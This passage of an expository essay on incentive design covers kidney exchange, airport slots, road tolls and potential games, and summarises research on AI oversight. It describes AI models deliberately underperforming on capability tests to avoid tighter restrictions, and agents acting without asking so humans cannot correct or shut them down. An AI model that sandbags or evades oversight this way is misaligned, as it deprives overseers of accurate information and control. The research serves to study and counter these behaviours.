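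The loss tends to zero as more buyers and sellers trade the same kind of object. With public goods, the problem gets worse as the group grows, because each person's report has less effect on whether the good gets built, so everyone is more tempted to understate its worth.

### Nodes that can hide what they have but cannot invent it

So far we have assumed that a node can report any cost. Often, though, the centre can ask the node to demonstrate its capacity. A factory can leave a machine idle while the inspector visits, but it can't show the inspector a machine it doesn't own. This makes the centre's task easier, since it only has to guard against nodes that understate their capacity.

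Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to *sandbagging*, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on tests. As in their model of a monitor, the correct action is a number between 0 and 1, and the AI overshoots it by its bias. Here the AI also can't take actions above its capability. The human tests the AI and caps its actions according to the score. Only a strong AI can pass a hard test, though it can also fail on purpose.

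If the human knew the AI's bias, the best cap would be 1 minus the bias, so a more biased AI would get a tighter cap. But a strong AI can always get the treatment meant for a weak one. The human can therefore rely on the scores only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap.

Suppose first that more capable systems are less biased, with a bias of 0.5 minus 0.4 times capability. An AI with capability 0.9 then has a bias of 0.14 and should get a cap of 0.86, while one with capability 1 should get 0.90. The stronger AI gets more freedom by doing its best, and the weaker one cannot imitate it. The human does as well as if they had known the AI's capability and bias from the start.

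If more capable systems are more biased, the tests are useless. For example, if the bias is 0.4 times capability minus 0.1, an AI with capability 0.8 should get a cap of 0.78, and one with capability 1 should get 0.70. The stronger AI would fail the hardest tests on purpose to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case the human can do no better than to skip the testing and set one cap for everyone. If capability is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75 by their formula. If moderately capable systems are the most biased, the best policy is to set the same cap across a middle range of capability and loosen it for systems that prove they are highly capable.

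The result bears on the policies of AI developers who impose stricter safeguards on models that score higher on tests of dangerous capability. Such a policy gives a model that anticipates the consequences a reason to score low, and Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did so when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. However, the theoretical model is very simple and assumes that the human knows exactly how bias varies with capability. Developers would most like to learn this relationship, and without knowing it they cannot tell whether a low score is informative.

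Nodes will reveal everything they have only if revealing more never leaves them worse off. This condition also applies outside AI, and kidney exchange shows how hard it is to meet.

### Kidney exchange

A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position. National platforms look for such swaps among the pairs that hospitals submit. But a hospital can arrange a swap between two of its own pairs and never tell the platform about them.

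Even a hospital that cares only about its own patients may do this. Suppose seven pairs are in a row, and each can swap only with a neighbour. Hospital A has pairs 2, 3 and 7, and hospital B has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6. An efficient plan gets kidneys for six patients, the most possible, and leaves out pair 1, 3, 5 or 7. Whichever it leaves out, one hospital could have got kidneys for all its patients by hiding two pairs. If the platform leaves out 3 or 7, hospital A could have swapped 2 with 3 in-house and submitted only 7, which the platform would then match with 6. If it leaves out 1 or 5, hospital B could have swapped 5 with 6 in-house, and the platform would then match 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

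*Mix and Match* (2010) concludes that no rule that always finds the most kidney swaps can make submitting every patient-donor pair a dominant strategy for hospitals. Random selection helps to a limited extent. According to *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024), one randomised rule achieves at least half the maximum number of swaps, but no rule that removes the incentive to withhold pairs can guarantee more than seven-eighths.

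*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) combined records of every kidney exchange transplant in the United States from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three largest exchange platforms. Hospitals arranged 62% of these transplants internally. By 2014, the country was performing about 800 exchange transplants a year.

Kidney exchanges within hospitals wasted a larger share of kidneys from donors with blood type O than exchanges on the National Kidney Registry, the largest platform. Patients of any blood type can accept a type O kidney if their tissue is also compatible, but patients with type O can accept only type O kidneys, so giving one to anybody else usually wastes it. On the Registry, 6.5% of O donors gave to patients with another blood type, compared with 22.8% in exchanges within hospitals. One good reason for such a transplant is that the patient's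 immune system rejects almost every other kidney. That was true of about half of these cases on the Registry, but of almost none within hospitals.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how many transplants a platform produces from a given number of donors. The Registry got about 0.51 transplants per donor, while a median-sized hospital working alone would get 0.16. They conclude that fragmentation prevents about 500 transplants a year, assuming that hospitals' own patients resemble those on the Registry. Other assumptions about the patients give estimates between 430 and 645. Counting only the hospitals that don't use the Registry at all gives about 240, which they consider a cautious estimate.

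One cause is that platforms reward the wrong thing. What a hospital gets for submitting a pair is a chance that the platform will find that patient a kidney. What the platform gets is the number of additional transplants the pair makes possible, and the two can be far apart:

| What the hospital submits | Chance of a match | Additional transplants |
|---|---|---|
| An unpaired O donor willing to give to a stranger | 0.93 | 1.74 |
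| An easily matched pair, such as an A patient with an O donor | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| A pair in low demand, such as an O patient with an A donor | 0.36 | 0.05 |

A hospital with two easily matched patient-donor pairs can do two transplants itself, or submit the pairs to the platform and expect 1.6 transplants for its own patients. The platform would produce almost three transplants in total from those pairs. Agarwal and colleagues propose giving hospitals points for the additional transplants their submissions make possible, which the hospitals can spend on getting their own patients matched. The platform has plenty of hard-to-match patients to choose from, so it can favour one hospital's patients over another's without reducing the total number of transplants.

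Points would not solve the whole problem, because many hospitals don't behave as if they were maximising transplants for their patients. Small hospitals have the least chance of finding a swap in-house, yet they are the least likely to join the Registry. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to cost. A transplant is worth over $1 million to society, but a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 for it, before expenses, and must pay the platform's fees and do the paperwork. The researchers therefore suggest that insurers reimburse these costs or that the government require hospitals to take part.

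The platforms have tried several milder remedies. They have long rewarded a hospital that submits an unpaired donor by finding a kidney for one of its unpaired patients. The National Kidney Registry (2021) ranked hospitals by how much "liquidity" they contributed. It also accepts pairs who are already compatible but hope for a better match. These pairs bring in more O donors, and the National Kidney Registry (2024) credits them with cutting the median wait for type O from 3.4 months to 2.5. This is the Registry's own figure and has no comparison group.

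The public programme run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) surveyed transplant professionals and received 543 replies. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, a 2015 proposal by Woodbury and Stewart, reports that 57% of respondents saw too little incentive to submit pairs they could match internally. The proposal gave extra priority to swaps within one hospital, which reduces the risk to a hospital of submitting such pairs. It also gave more priority to patients who are hard to match, which is fair to them but raises the reward for pairs that hospitals were already submitting. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* confirms that the programme adopted revised points.

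More hospitals now take part in the National Kidney Registry. It counts 102 member centres in 2026, while Agarwal and colleagues found 68 hospitals that had done at least one transplant through it between 2012 and 2014. But membership is weak evidence of how many pairs hospitals hide, because the hospitals that used the Registry in the earlier data still arranged 41% of their exchange transplants elsewhere.

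Stronger rules can drive hospitals away. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) describes a rule under which no hospital gains by hiding patient-donor pairs, but a hospital that has found an unpaired donor might do better by staying out, so the rule fails the participation constraint. Partway through a chain of transplants, a hospital could also falsely claim that a donor had backed out, then use the kidney for its own patients. A gentler approach is to make participation more valuable. In simulations of a possible German programme, *Designing a kidney exchange program in Germany* finds that allowing three-way swaps and unpaired donors increases the number of transplants and makes hospitals more willing to join.

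### Airport slots

When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at an American airport, the Federal Aviation Administration holds flights on the ground and rations the landing slots. It needs to know which flights are late or cancelled, and only the airlines can tell it.

Until the late 1990s, the agency assigned slots in order of airlines' latest estimated arrival times. Suppose fog halves an airport's capacity from 8:00 onwards, so a flight due at 9:00 gets a slot at about 10:00. Suppose also that a mechanical fault prevents the plane from arriving before 10:00. If the airline doesn't report the fault, the flight keeps its slot and the fog adds no further delay. If the airline reports it, the flight is queued as a 10:00 arrival and gets a slot at about 12:00. Airlines called this the double penalty. An airline that reported a cancellation also lost the slot, often to a competitor,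 so it had little reason to report promptly.

The new system, ration-by-schedule, assigns slots according to the published timetable, so an airline no longer loses its place by reporting a delay. An airline that cancels a flight keeps the slot and can use it for another of its flights. If none of them can arrive in time to use it, a procedure called compression moves other airlines' flights into earlier slots and gives the airline one of the later slots this frees.

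The new rule works without payments by separating a node's entitlement from its report and giving the node something in return for what it discloses. It is still imperfect. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) showed that compression gives airlines no reason to misstate when their flights can arrive, but fails to protect a form of the airlines' property rights in their slots. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) found that strong incentives to report delays and cancellations conflict with full efficiency here too.

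### People who misreport when honesty is best

A dominant strategy helps only if nodes recognise it. Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) ran laboratory auctions in which the winner paid the second-highest bid, and participants kept bidding more than the item was worth to them. When the price instead rose step by step until only one bidder was left, participants soon learned to drop out when it reached that value, although the two auctions give the same result if everyone plays well.

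In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Shengwu Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst possible outcome of following it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A player can then see that the strategy is best without working through what everyone else might do.

The rule that pays A and B 9 each is not obvious in this sense. B may sell nothing and earn 0 if it honestly reports 5, but it might receive 20 if it claims 7. To see that the lie never helps, B has to compare the two reports for each possible combination of the others' reports.

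The centre can get the same result by calling out a falling price. The price starts at, say, 12, any node may leave at any time, and the price stops falling when two are left. C leaves at 9, and A and B supply the parts at that price. While the price is above B's cost of 5, B would get nothing by leaving and can't lose by staying, since it can still leave later. Below 5, staying could only lead to a loss. A falling price also helps when nodes don't trust the centre's promises, because the centre learns only that A and B can produce for less than 9 and so can't use their exact costs against them later.

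Li tested the idea with groups of four people who divided four cash prizes. In one version, everyone submitted a ranking of the prizes, and a computer went through the players in order of priority and gave each the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other version, players took turns picking a prize. Honest play gives the same result in both versions, but about 36% of the ranking games departed from that result, compared with 7% of the turn-taking games.

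Li's theory may not fully explain why people bid more accurately in clock auctions. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated his experiment in *Obviousness Around the Clock* (2022) and added intermediate versions. People bid more accurately when they saw a price clock, even if they had already submitted their bids, and when they learned that others had dropped out. Letting them bid during the auction, which is what makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, had no significant effect of its own. The results still support using a clock.

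Misreporting also happens when much more is at stake. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2021) studied applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. The system made honest ranking a dominant strategy, and applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. Many ranked the unfunded place higher, although the scholarship came with no conditions. A centre that relies on a truthful rule should therefore explain it and not treat every false report as an attempt to cheat.

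### An untested design for authorising AI agents

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes asking the people affected by an AI agent whether it should keep running. Supporters and opponents pledge money, and the system adds the square roots of each side's pledges and squares the sum. Five supporters who pledge 4 each count for 100, while one opponent who pledges 36 counts for 36. If the supporters lead by a large enough margin, the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing power. A separate safety limit applies regardless of the vote. To encourage operators to join, the scheme caps their legal liability as long as they follow the rules.

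Chandra and colleagues prove that people whom the agent harms never gain by pledging on the wrong side. The same is true of supporters only if their pledge plus the bonus paid when authorisation fails is no more than the agent is worth to them. Otherwise, supporters may prefer authorisation to fail. Chandra and colleagues take their assumption about how much each person will pledge from earlier work.

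The formula is also easy to exploit if people can lend each other money. If the opponent in the example gave two friends 12 each to pledge and pledged the remaining 12 himself, his side would count for 108 and win. Chandra and colleagues leave this problem to other safeguards. For them, the main open question is how to stop an agent from influencing the people who vote on it. They have not tested the design.

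### How misreporting shows in data

The centre can't see the truth directly, but it can check whether nodes use their resources differently inside and outside the scheme, as the comparison of O donors did for hospitals. A simple count would have been less convincing because O donors are scarce on every exchange platform, partly for an innocent reason. Van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* that an O donor's blood type never rules out the intended patient, so fewer O donors need a swap. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for how hospitals used the O donors they kept.

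Reports may also change with factors that should not affect them. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, a node should report the same cost whether it has two rivals or ten. If its reported cost falls when rivals appear, the node was probably overstating it or has misunderstood the rule. Similarly, airlines that report cancellations only after the agency has handed out the slots may be holding the news back, particularly if they report earlier once the rule changes.

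Some choices are mistakes whatever the node might reasonably want, such as turning down a scholarship with no conditions. A centre can include a few such choices in its forms. If many nodes get them wrong, the centre should suspect confusion before dishonesty, and a clearer procedure will probably help more than a larger payment.

When nodes may be hiding what they can do, the centre can give similar tests to two groups of similar nodes, telling one group that a high score will bring tighter limits and the other that it will not. Lower scores in the first group suggest that some nodes are holding back. Similar scores are weaker evidence that they are not, because nodes that doubt the centre's promise may hold back in both groups.

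## Rewarding local choices by their effect on the central objective

A node that has reported honestly still makes its own choices. A driver picks a road, a household sets its heater, and an AI agent decides whether to check with a human before it acts. The centre wants each node to consider how its choice affects the whole system. The simplest way to encourage this is to give every node a share of the overall result, but that incentive is usually too weak.

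### Free-riding in teams

Suppose ten nodes work on a common project. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and a node that supplies effort e bears a cost of e²/2. The best effort is 1 per node, because beyond that extra effort costs more than it adds. Output is then 10 and the total cost is 5, leaving a surplus of 5. But if the nodes split the output equally, each gets only a tenth of what its effort adds while bearing the whole cost of that effort. Each node therefore stops at an effort of 0.1, and the surplus falls to 0.95.

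Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if the nodes' shares always add up to the whole output, no way of dividing it, equal or unequal, makes efficient effort a Nash equilibrium. A node chooses the efficient effort only if its pay rises by 1 whenever output rises by 1. With ten nodes, total pay would have to rise by 10, but the nodes have only 1 more unit of output to share.

The centre can avoid this problem if it may pay out more or less than the team produces. For example, it could pay each node the entire output minus a fixed fee of 9. Each node then supplies an effort of 1, output is 10, and each receives 1. But if one node does nothing, output falls to 9, no node is paid, and the centre keeps everything. The centre would gain from sabotage, which gives the nodes a reason to distrust it.

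Another option is to pay each node 1 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. If the other nine work, the tenth does best to work too. But if no other node works, a single node would have to supply an effort of 10, at a cost of 50, to earn 1. So it is also an equilibrium for no node to work.

Real output also depends on luck and is hard to measure, so nodes that dislike risk will want extra pay if their income depends on it. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies how a centre should choose the size of a team and its rewards together. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus of b for every unit of measured team output. For a team of n agents, the best bonus is

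b = q / (1 + r c σ² G(n))

Here q is the value of a unit of output to the centre, r is the agents' dislike of risk, c determines how costly effort is, and σ²G(n) is the variance of the measurement error. Ray assumes this variance grows faster than team size.

Suppose q is 1, G(n) is n², and rcσ² is 0.01. The best team then has ten agents with a bonus of 0.5. If the variance quadruples, the centre should cut the team to five and leave the bonus at 0.5. This gives it 25% more profit than keeping all ten agents and cutting the bonus to 0.2, which is the best bonus for a team of ten.

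Ray's proof is narrower than the summary, which presents it as a general result that team size should change with circumstances and incentives should not. The bonus stays exactly constant only if G is a power of n, as in the example. For other functions, the bonus still changes, but by less than it would with a fixed team. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about measurement error. If the errors for different agents were independent, the variance would grow only in proportion to team size, so profit would rise with every agent added and there would be no best team size. Ray offers no data on how measurement error grows in teams of AI agents.

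Free-riding is not a problem in this model because the payments need not add up to the output. In the team of ten, each agent gets half of every unit the team produces, so the bonuses come to five times the output. The centre recovers the money by making the fixed payments negative. If c is 1, each agent pays 2.25 to join. Like Myerson's manager, who had to put up collateral, a node needs capital to accept such a contract.

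### The difference reward

The centre can reduce the risk to a node by paying it only for what it changes itself. To see which payments give the right incentive, let W be the central objective. When a node changes its action, its pay must change by exactly as much as W. The payment must therefore have this form:

payment = W + (any amount that the node's own action cannot affect)

In the team example, the second term was a fixed −9. The *difference reward* uses the value the objective would have had without the node:

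difference reward = (W with the node's action) − (W without it)

If all ten nodes work, output is 10 with any given node and 9 without it, so the node's reward is the difference, 1. If one of the others does nothing, output is 9 with the node and 8 without it, so the other node's idleness doesn't reduce its reward. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments use the same subtraction but apply it to reported costs instead of actions.

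The difference reward requires more information than a share of output does. The centre has to work out what would have happened without the node, which it cannot do from total output alone. It needs either a record of what each node did or a good model of the system.

Difference rewards need not add up to the value the agents create. Suppose a machine worth 10 needs two parts, each from a separate supplier. If either part is missing, the machine is worth nothing, so each supplier's difference reward is 10 and the centre pays 20. If both suppliers instead provided both parts, removing one supplier would not reduce the machine's value, so each would earn nothing. The incentives are right in both cases, but in the first the centre must be able to cover a shortfall of 10.

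### A toll that does the same job

If nodes already bear some of the harm their choices cause, the centre needs to charge them only for the rest. Suppose ten drivers can take a wide road, which always takes 10 minutes, or a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as it has users. The centre wants to minimise total travel time.

When drivers choose for themselves, nine or ten take the narrow road. If eight are on it, a driver on the wide road can save a minute by switching. If nine are on it, the last driver takes 10 minutes on either road. The total time is 91 minutes with nine drivers on the narrow road and 100 with ten, which is the same total as if the narrow road did not exist.

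When k drivers use the narrow road, they spend k minutes each, or k² minutes combined. One driver therefore adds k² − (k − 1)², or 2k − 1, minutes to the combined time. The driver spends k of those minutes on the road, and the other k − 1 come from delaying each of the other drivers by one minute. The right toll is therefore k − 1, measured in minutes of a driver's time. The wide road has no toll because a driver there doesn't delay anyone.

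| Drivers on the narrow road | Time on that road | Toll | Time plus toll | Total time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 76 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 100 |

With the toll, exactly five drivers take the narrow road. Each bears a cost of 9, which is less than 10, and a sixth would bear 11. The total travel time is 75 minutes, the lowest possible.

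The drivers may still dislike the toll, because together they now bear 75 minutes of travel and tolls equivalent to 20 minutes, which is more than the 91 minutes they might have spent before. The centre can offset the tolls by refunding every driver a fixed amount equivalent to 2 minutes. It should not divide up whatever it collects, because a driver who moved to the narrow road would then increase everyone's refund, including their own. Under that scheme, nobody would gain by leaving the narrow road when six drivers were on it, so total travel time could settle at 76 minutes.

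### What a potential game guarantees

The drivers' choice of road is a *potential game*. In such a game, when any player changes their own move, one common function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff:

uᵢ(new move) − uᵢ(old move) = Φ(new move) − Φ(old move)

Here uᵢ is the player's payoff and Φ is the potential, and the equation must hold whatever the other players do. Suppose the toll is in force and a fifth driver joins four others on the narrow road. The fifth driver's cost falls from 10 to 9, and the total time falls from 76 to 75. If a sixth joins, that driver's cost and the total time both rise by 1. With the toll, the potential is therefore minus the total time, which is the central objective.

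Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trace the idea to Robert Rosenthal, who showed in 1973 that games of congestion always have such a function. Monderer and Shapley gave the general theory in 1996. It follows that the drivers were already playing a potential game before the toll. With k drivers on the narrow road, they were unknowingly minimising this sum:

(1 + 2 + … + k) + 10 × (10 − k)

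The sum is 65 when five drivers take the narrow road and reaches its minimum of 55 when nine or ten do. This sum doesn't matter to anyone. With the toll, the drivers minimise total travel time instead. For a game to serve the centre, its potential must equal the central objective or at least rise and fall with it.

In a potential game where each node has a finite number of options and the nodes move one at a time, the nodes eventually settle, because every selfish improvement raises the potential and the potential cannot rise forever. They settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no node can do better by changing only its own choice. If the potential is the central objective, the best outcome for the centre is always one of these equilibria, since no node could improve on it alone.

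But there may also be worse equilibria. Suppose two divisions can each use old or new software, and the firm earns 3 if both use the old, 10 if both use the new, and nothing if they differ. If both start with the old software, neither gains by switching alone, even if its reward matches the firm's earnings exactly, so they have to switch together for the firm to earn 10.

The *price of anarchy* compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. For the drivers, the ratio is 1.33 (100/75) without the toll and 1 with it. For the two divisions, the best outcome is 3.3 times as good as the worst equilibrium, so aligned rewards alone can still leave a large loss.

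Nodes can also take a long time to reach an equilibrium. In some congestion games, the number of improving moves grows exponentially with the number of players. But Overman and Bayati cite proofs that nodes which learn gradually get close to an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially.

If all the nodes move at once, they may never settle. Suppose all ten drivers are on the narrow road and pay a toll of 9. Each sees that the wide road would be cheaper, so the next day all ten take it. The narrow road is now empty, so they all go back. Their total travel time is 100 minutes every day. A centre can prevent this by letting only a few nodes adjust at a time or by having each node adjust in small steps.

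### Letting a market find the price

The road toll is easy to calculate because the centre knows how traffic affects delay. The right electricity price is harder for an operator to calculate because it depends on how much each household needs power at that moment.

Suppose a local line can power only two of three water heaters for the next few minutes. Running them is worth 10, 7 and 4 cents to their owners, and each heater's controller submits this value as a bid. The two highest bidders get power, and each pays the highest losing bid, 4 cents. If either dropped out, the third heater could run, so each pays for the loss it causes the third owner, as with the road toll. The operator does not need to know anything about the households beforehand.

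The GridWise Olympic Peninsula project in the United States tested such a market for a year in more than a hundred households, using a two-sided auction that ran in real time. The economist Lynne Kiesling, who works on such systems, reports on her site Knowledge Problem that households that paid the real-time price saved 27% on their bills and cut their peak demand by 15% to 17%. The market also kept the local line within its capacity, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts during the project.

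The bill savings are weak evidence that the market allocated power well, because cheap power can also lower bills. Kiesling also doesn't say what the savings are relative to, and households that agree to such a trial may be unusually flexible. The capacity limit is a better test of coordination, since too much demand at one time would have breached it regardless of the average price.

Kiesling contrasts this design with one in which the operator calculates a price from forecasts and past costs, without input from the devices, and then sends it to them. When devices bid, excess demand raises the price within minutes, and the higher price reduces demand. Bidding helps only if the market clears before the damage occurs and no bidder is large enough to gain by distorting the price.

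### Calculating prices for AI agents

When the centre has an exact formula for its objective, it can use calculus to find the price for each agent. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, proposes this for systems of AI agents. A planner writes down a loss, a number it wants to minimise, and uses backpropagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks, to calculate how a small change in each agent's action would affect that loss. Each agent receives its result as a price and subtracts its own marginal cost, which the planner never sees.

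In Grassi's simplest example, two agents must produce a target total. Suppose the target is 10 and the planner's loss is the square of the shortfall. Agent 1 has a private cost equal to the square of its output, while agent 2 can produce for free. If each starts at 4, the total is 2 short, and the planner offers both a price of 4 per unit. An extra unit costs agent 1 about 8, so it cuts production, while agent 2 expands. As they keep adjusting, agent 1's output goes to 0 and agent 2's to 10, which meets the target at the lowest cost without the planner needing to know which agent has lower costs.

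The payment behind these prices has the same form as the difference reward, which is minus the planner's loss plus a term that the agent cannot affect. The agents therefore play a potential game whose potential is minus the total of the planner's loss and the agents' costs. Grassi proves that the only equilibrium is the best outcome if this total is smooth and strictly convex in all the actions together. Strict convexity means that a plan halfway between two others always has a lower total than the average of their totals, so there is a single lowest point and no other place where agents could get stuck.

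This assumption rules out the example of the two software systems, where the halfway plan was the worst. It also rules out choices between separate options, such as which program to run or whether to delete a file. Such choices make up much of what AI agents do. Grassi suggests language models as possible agents, but the experiments use only numerical simulations.

Grassi's simulations confirm the theory's predictions. They compare the prices with free-riding, in which each agent bears an equal share of the planner's loss. Free-riding produced 9.1 times as much loss as the prices did with 100 identical agents, and 1.6 times as much with five different electricity producers. In a test without convexity, which the theory does not cover, the agents settled on a plan 45% better than free-riding but 62% worse than the best plan.

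Grassi also tested up to ten million agents and found that the work in each round grows roughly in proportion to their number. When the loss depends on the agents' total output, the number of rounds also grows in proportion, so ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as much work. The planner must also know how steeply the agents' private costs can rise, or it may allow steps so large that the agents overshoot and never settle.

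Grassi acknowledges that the scheme makes good behaviour a Nash equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. The theory also does not cover agents that might stop adjusting early so that others have to work around them. The payments generally do not balance, and Grassi leaves open how to design them so that agents join voluntarily at an acceptable cost. The proposal is, in effect, a good way to calculate a toll when the planner already has a precise and well-behaved formula for what it wants, but writing that formula is often the hardest part.

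### When the centre does not share the nodes' interests

The road toll works because the centre and the driver both value the driver's time. Suppose instead that the centre cares only about noise on the narrow road. If it charges drivers for the noise they add, they will weigh the charge against the time they save, which the centre does not value. The centre must then either know the drivers' private interests well enough to offset them or set the charge so high that those interests hardly affect the drivers' choices.

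Ghavidel, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive Design in a Distributed Problem with Strategic Agents*, study this situation. An operator has its own objective, the agents carry out their own actions, and each agent's costs may depend on what the others do. In one example, agent 1 picks a number u₁, agent 2 picks a number u₂, and all three parties want their costs to be as low as possible:

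agent 1's cost = u₁² − 2u₁u₂

agent 2's cost = u₁u₂ − u₂

operator's cost = (u₁ − 0.75)² + (u₂ − 2)²

Without incentives, both agents choose 1 in equilibrium, and the operator's cost is 1.0625. The operator then charges agent 1 a fee of u₁² and pays agent 2 a flat 0.5. In the new equilibrium, agent 1 still chooses 1, but agent 2 chooses 2. The operator's cost falls to 0.0625, and the operator collects 0.5 more than it pays out. Agent 1 pays a fee of 1 but is better off, because agent 2's new choice lowers agent 1's cost by 2. Neither agent would gain by leaving the scheme.

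In the example, when agent 1 chooses 1, agent 2's cost is zero whatever it chooses, so it has no incentive to choose 2. The operator gets the result it wants only if agent 2 happens to choose 2.

Still, the example shows how an operator can charge agents that are free to leave. Agent 1 is willing to pay because the scheme changes what agent 2 does. Ghavidel and colleagues prove that the operator cannot charge such agents if each agent's cost depends only on its own action. An agent that leaves can then choose its best action, and the others cannot make it worse off. It will stay only if the operator charges it nothing or pays it, so the operator cannot recover its losses from the agents.

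Even when the agents affect one another, letting them opt out can undermine a scheme. If drivers could opt out of the toll and still use the narrow road, the five already on it would stop paying, and others would join them until the road was as crowded as before the toll. The toll therefore works only if the centre can exclude people who don't pay. Ghavidel and colleagues note that an operator who doesn't know the agents' costs cannot design one scheme that always both produces its preferred actions and keeps everyone willing to take part.

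Under a simpler rule, the operator bills each agent for the loss the operator would suffer if only that agent departed from the ideal plan. In the example, when both agents choose 1, the operator would bill agent 1 for 0.0625 and agent 2 for 1. This seems fair, and the bills cover the loss exactly if the agents ignore them when they act. But agents that expect the bill will change their behaviour, so the operator cannot assume that a fair division of past losses will lead to good choices in future.

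### Using rivals to correct each other

A centre may know what it wants in principle but be unable to recognise the correct action in a particular case. Bergemann and colleagues show how such a centre could use two biased AI agents to correct each other. Both agents know the correct action, but left alone, each takes an action that differs from it by that agent's own bias. The centre wants both actions to be correct but knows neither the correct action nor the biases.

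The solution is to make each agent's reward depend on the gap between the two actions, which the human can see. Suppose the human knows only that the biases are equal and opposite, for example 0.2 and −0.2. The reward formula of Bergemann and colleagues then becomes a simple penalty for disagreement:

penalty for each agent = ½ × (1/η − 1) × (gap between the actions)²

The human chooses η, and a smaller value makes the penalty harsher. If η is 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared gap. Agent 1 would like to be 0.2 too high and agent 2 0.2 too low, but the penalty gives both a strong reason to move closer together. In equilibrium, agent 1 is 0.02 too high and agent 2 is 0.02 too low. In general, each error is η/2 times the difference between the biases, here 0.05 × 0.4, so the human can make the errors as small as desired by lowering η.

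The agents meet near the correct action because their biases are equal in size and opposite in direction. If the biases are related differently, the human can adjust the penalties. For example, if agent 2's bias is always twice as large as agent 1's and in the opposite direction, the formula penalises agent 2 a little more than twice as heavily, which moves the meeting point back to the correct action.

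The human must therefore know exactly how one bias depends on the other. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the possible pairs of biases lie on a known curve, where agent 2's bias falls as agent 1's rises and is zero when agent 1's is zero. Each pair on the curve has a different gap between the two biases, so the human can identify the pair from the gap between the agents' actions.

If the assumption is wrong, the scheme can fail without any visible sign. For example, if both agents have a bias of 0.2, they take the same action, which is 0.2 too high, and incur no penalty. If the biases are 0.2 and 0.1, the same penalties leave both agents about 0.15 too high, which makes the less biased agent worse. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, since two models with similar training may well be biased in the same direction. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when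 the biases can take any combination of values.

### When an AI agent should ask for help

*The Oversight Game* applies the idea of a potential game to an AI agent's choice between acting alone and asking a human. At each step, the agent has a proposed action and chooses to "play" or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

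Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the agent can never benefit from acting alone in a way that harms the human. The game must be a potential game, and being asked more often must not benefit the human apart from its effect on the potential. Suppose the agent gains 3 by switching from "ask" to "play". In a potential game, the potential also rises by 3. The human's payoff is the potential plus a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour. By the second condition, that part does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the human gains at least 3.

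The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. An agent with its own aims need not be in a potential game with its overseer. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers, who can meet them by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The agent then cannot gain at the human's expense because their payoffs are identical.

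They also show that if each player's reward differs from the common one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent benefits from acting alone. The discount factor γ determines how much the future counts. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in one of their experiments is 50, so a small difference per step leaves little protection.

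Even a shared reward does not guarantee a safe outcome. Suppose an unsafe action reduces the shared reward by 50, and asking and overseeing reduce it by 0.1 each. If the agent asks and the human oversees, they lose only 0.2. But asking just loses 0.1 if the human always trusts the agent, and so does overseeing if the agent never asks. Never asking and never overseeing is therefore an equilibrium too, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. Like the two divisions with old software, the players have to change together. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight is stable as long as both players consider only safe alternatives, but this result does not rule out the unsafe equilibrium.

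In the experiments, the players did find the safe arrangement. In the first, an agent crossed a grid on a route it had learned before the researchers placed lava in three spots along it. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with random safe moves. At the start of training, the two players asked and oversaw about half the time, which gave them many chances to learn that doing both together helped. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the agent stopped entering the lava, and by the end the players intervened in only 28% of steps. They also avoided the lava completely when the researchers set different penalties for asking and overseeing, so the results can be much better than the theoretical limit suggests.

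The second experiment used two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one playing the agent and the other playing the human. The researchers built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email, payment services and smart locks, and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one, a user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. The researchers trained the models on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Each model learned separately, but both received the same reward.

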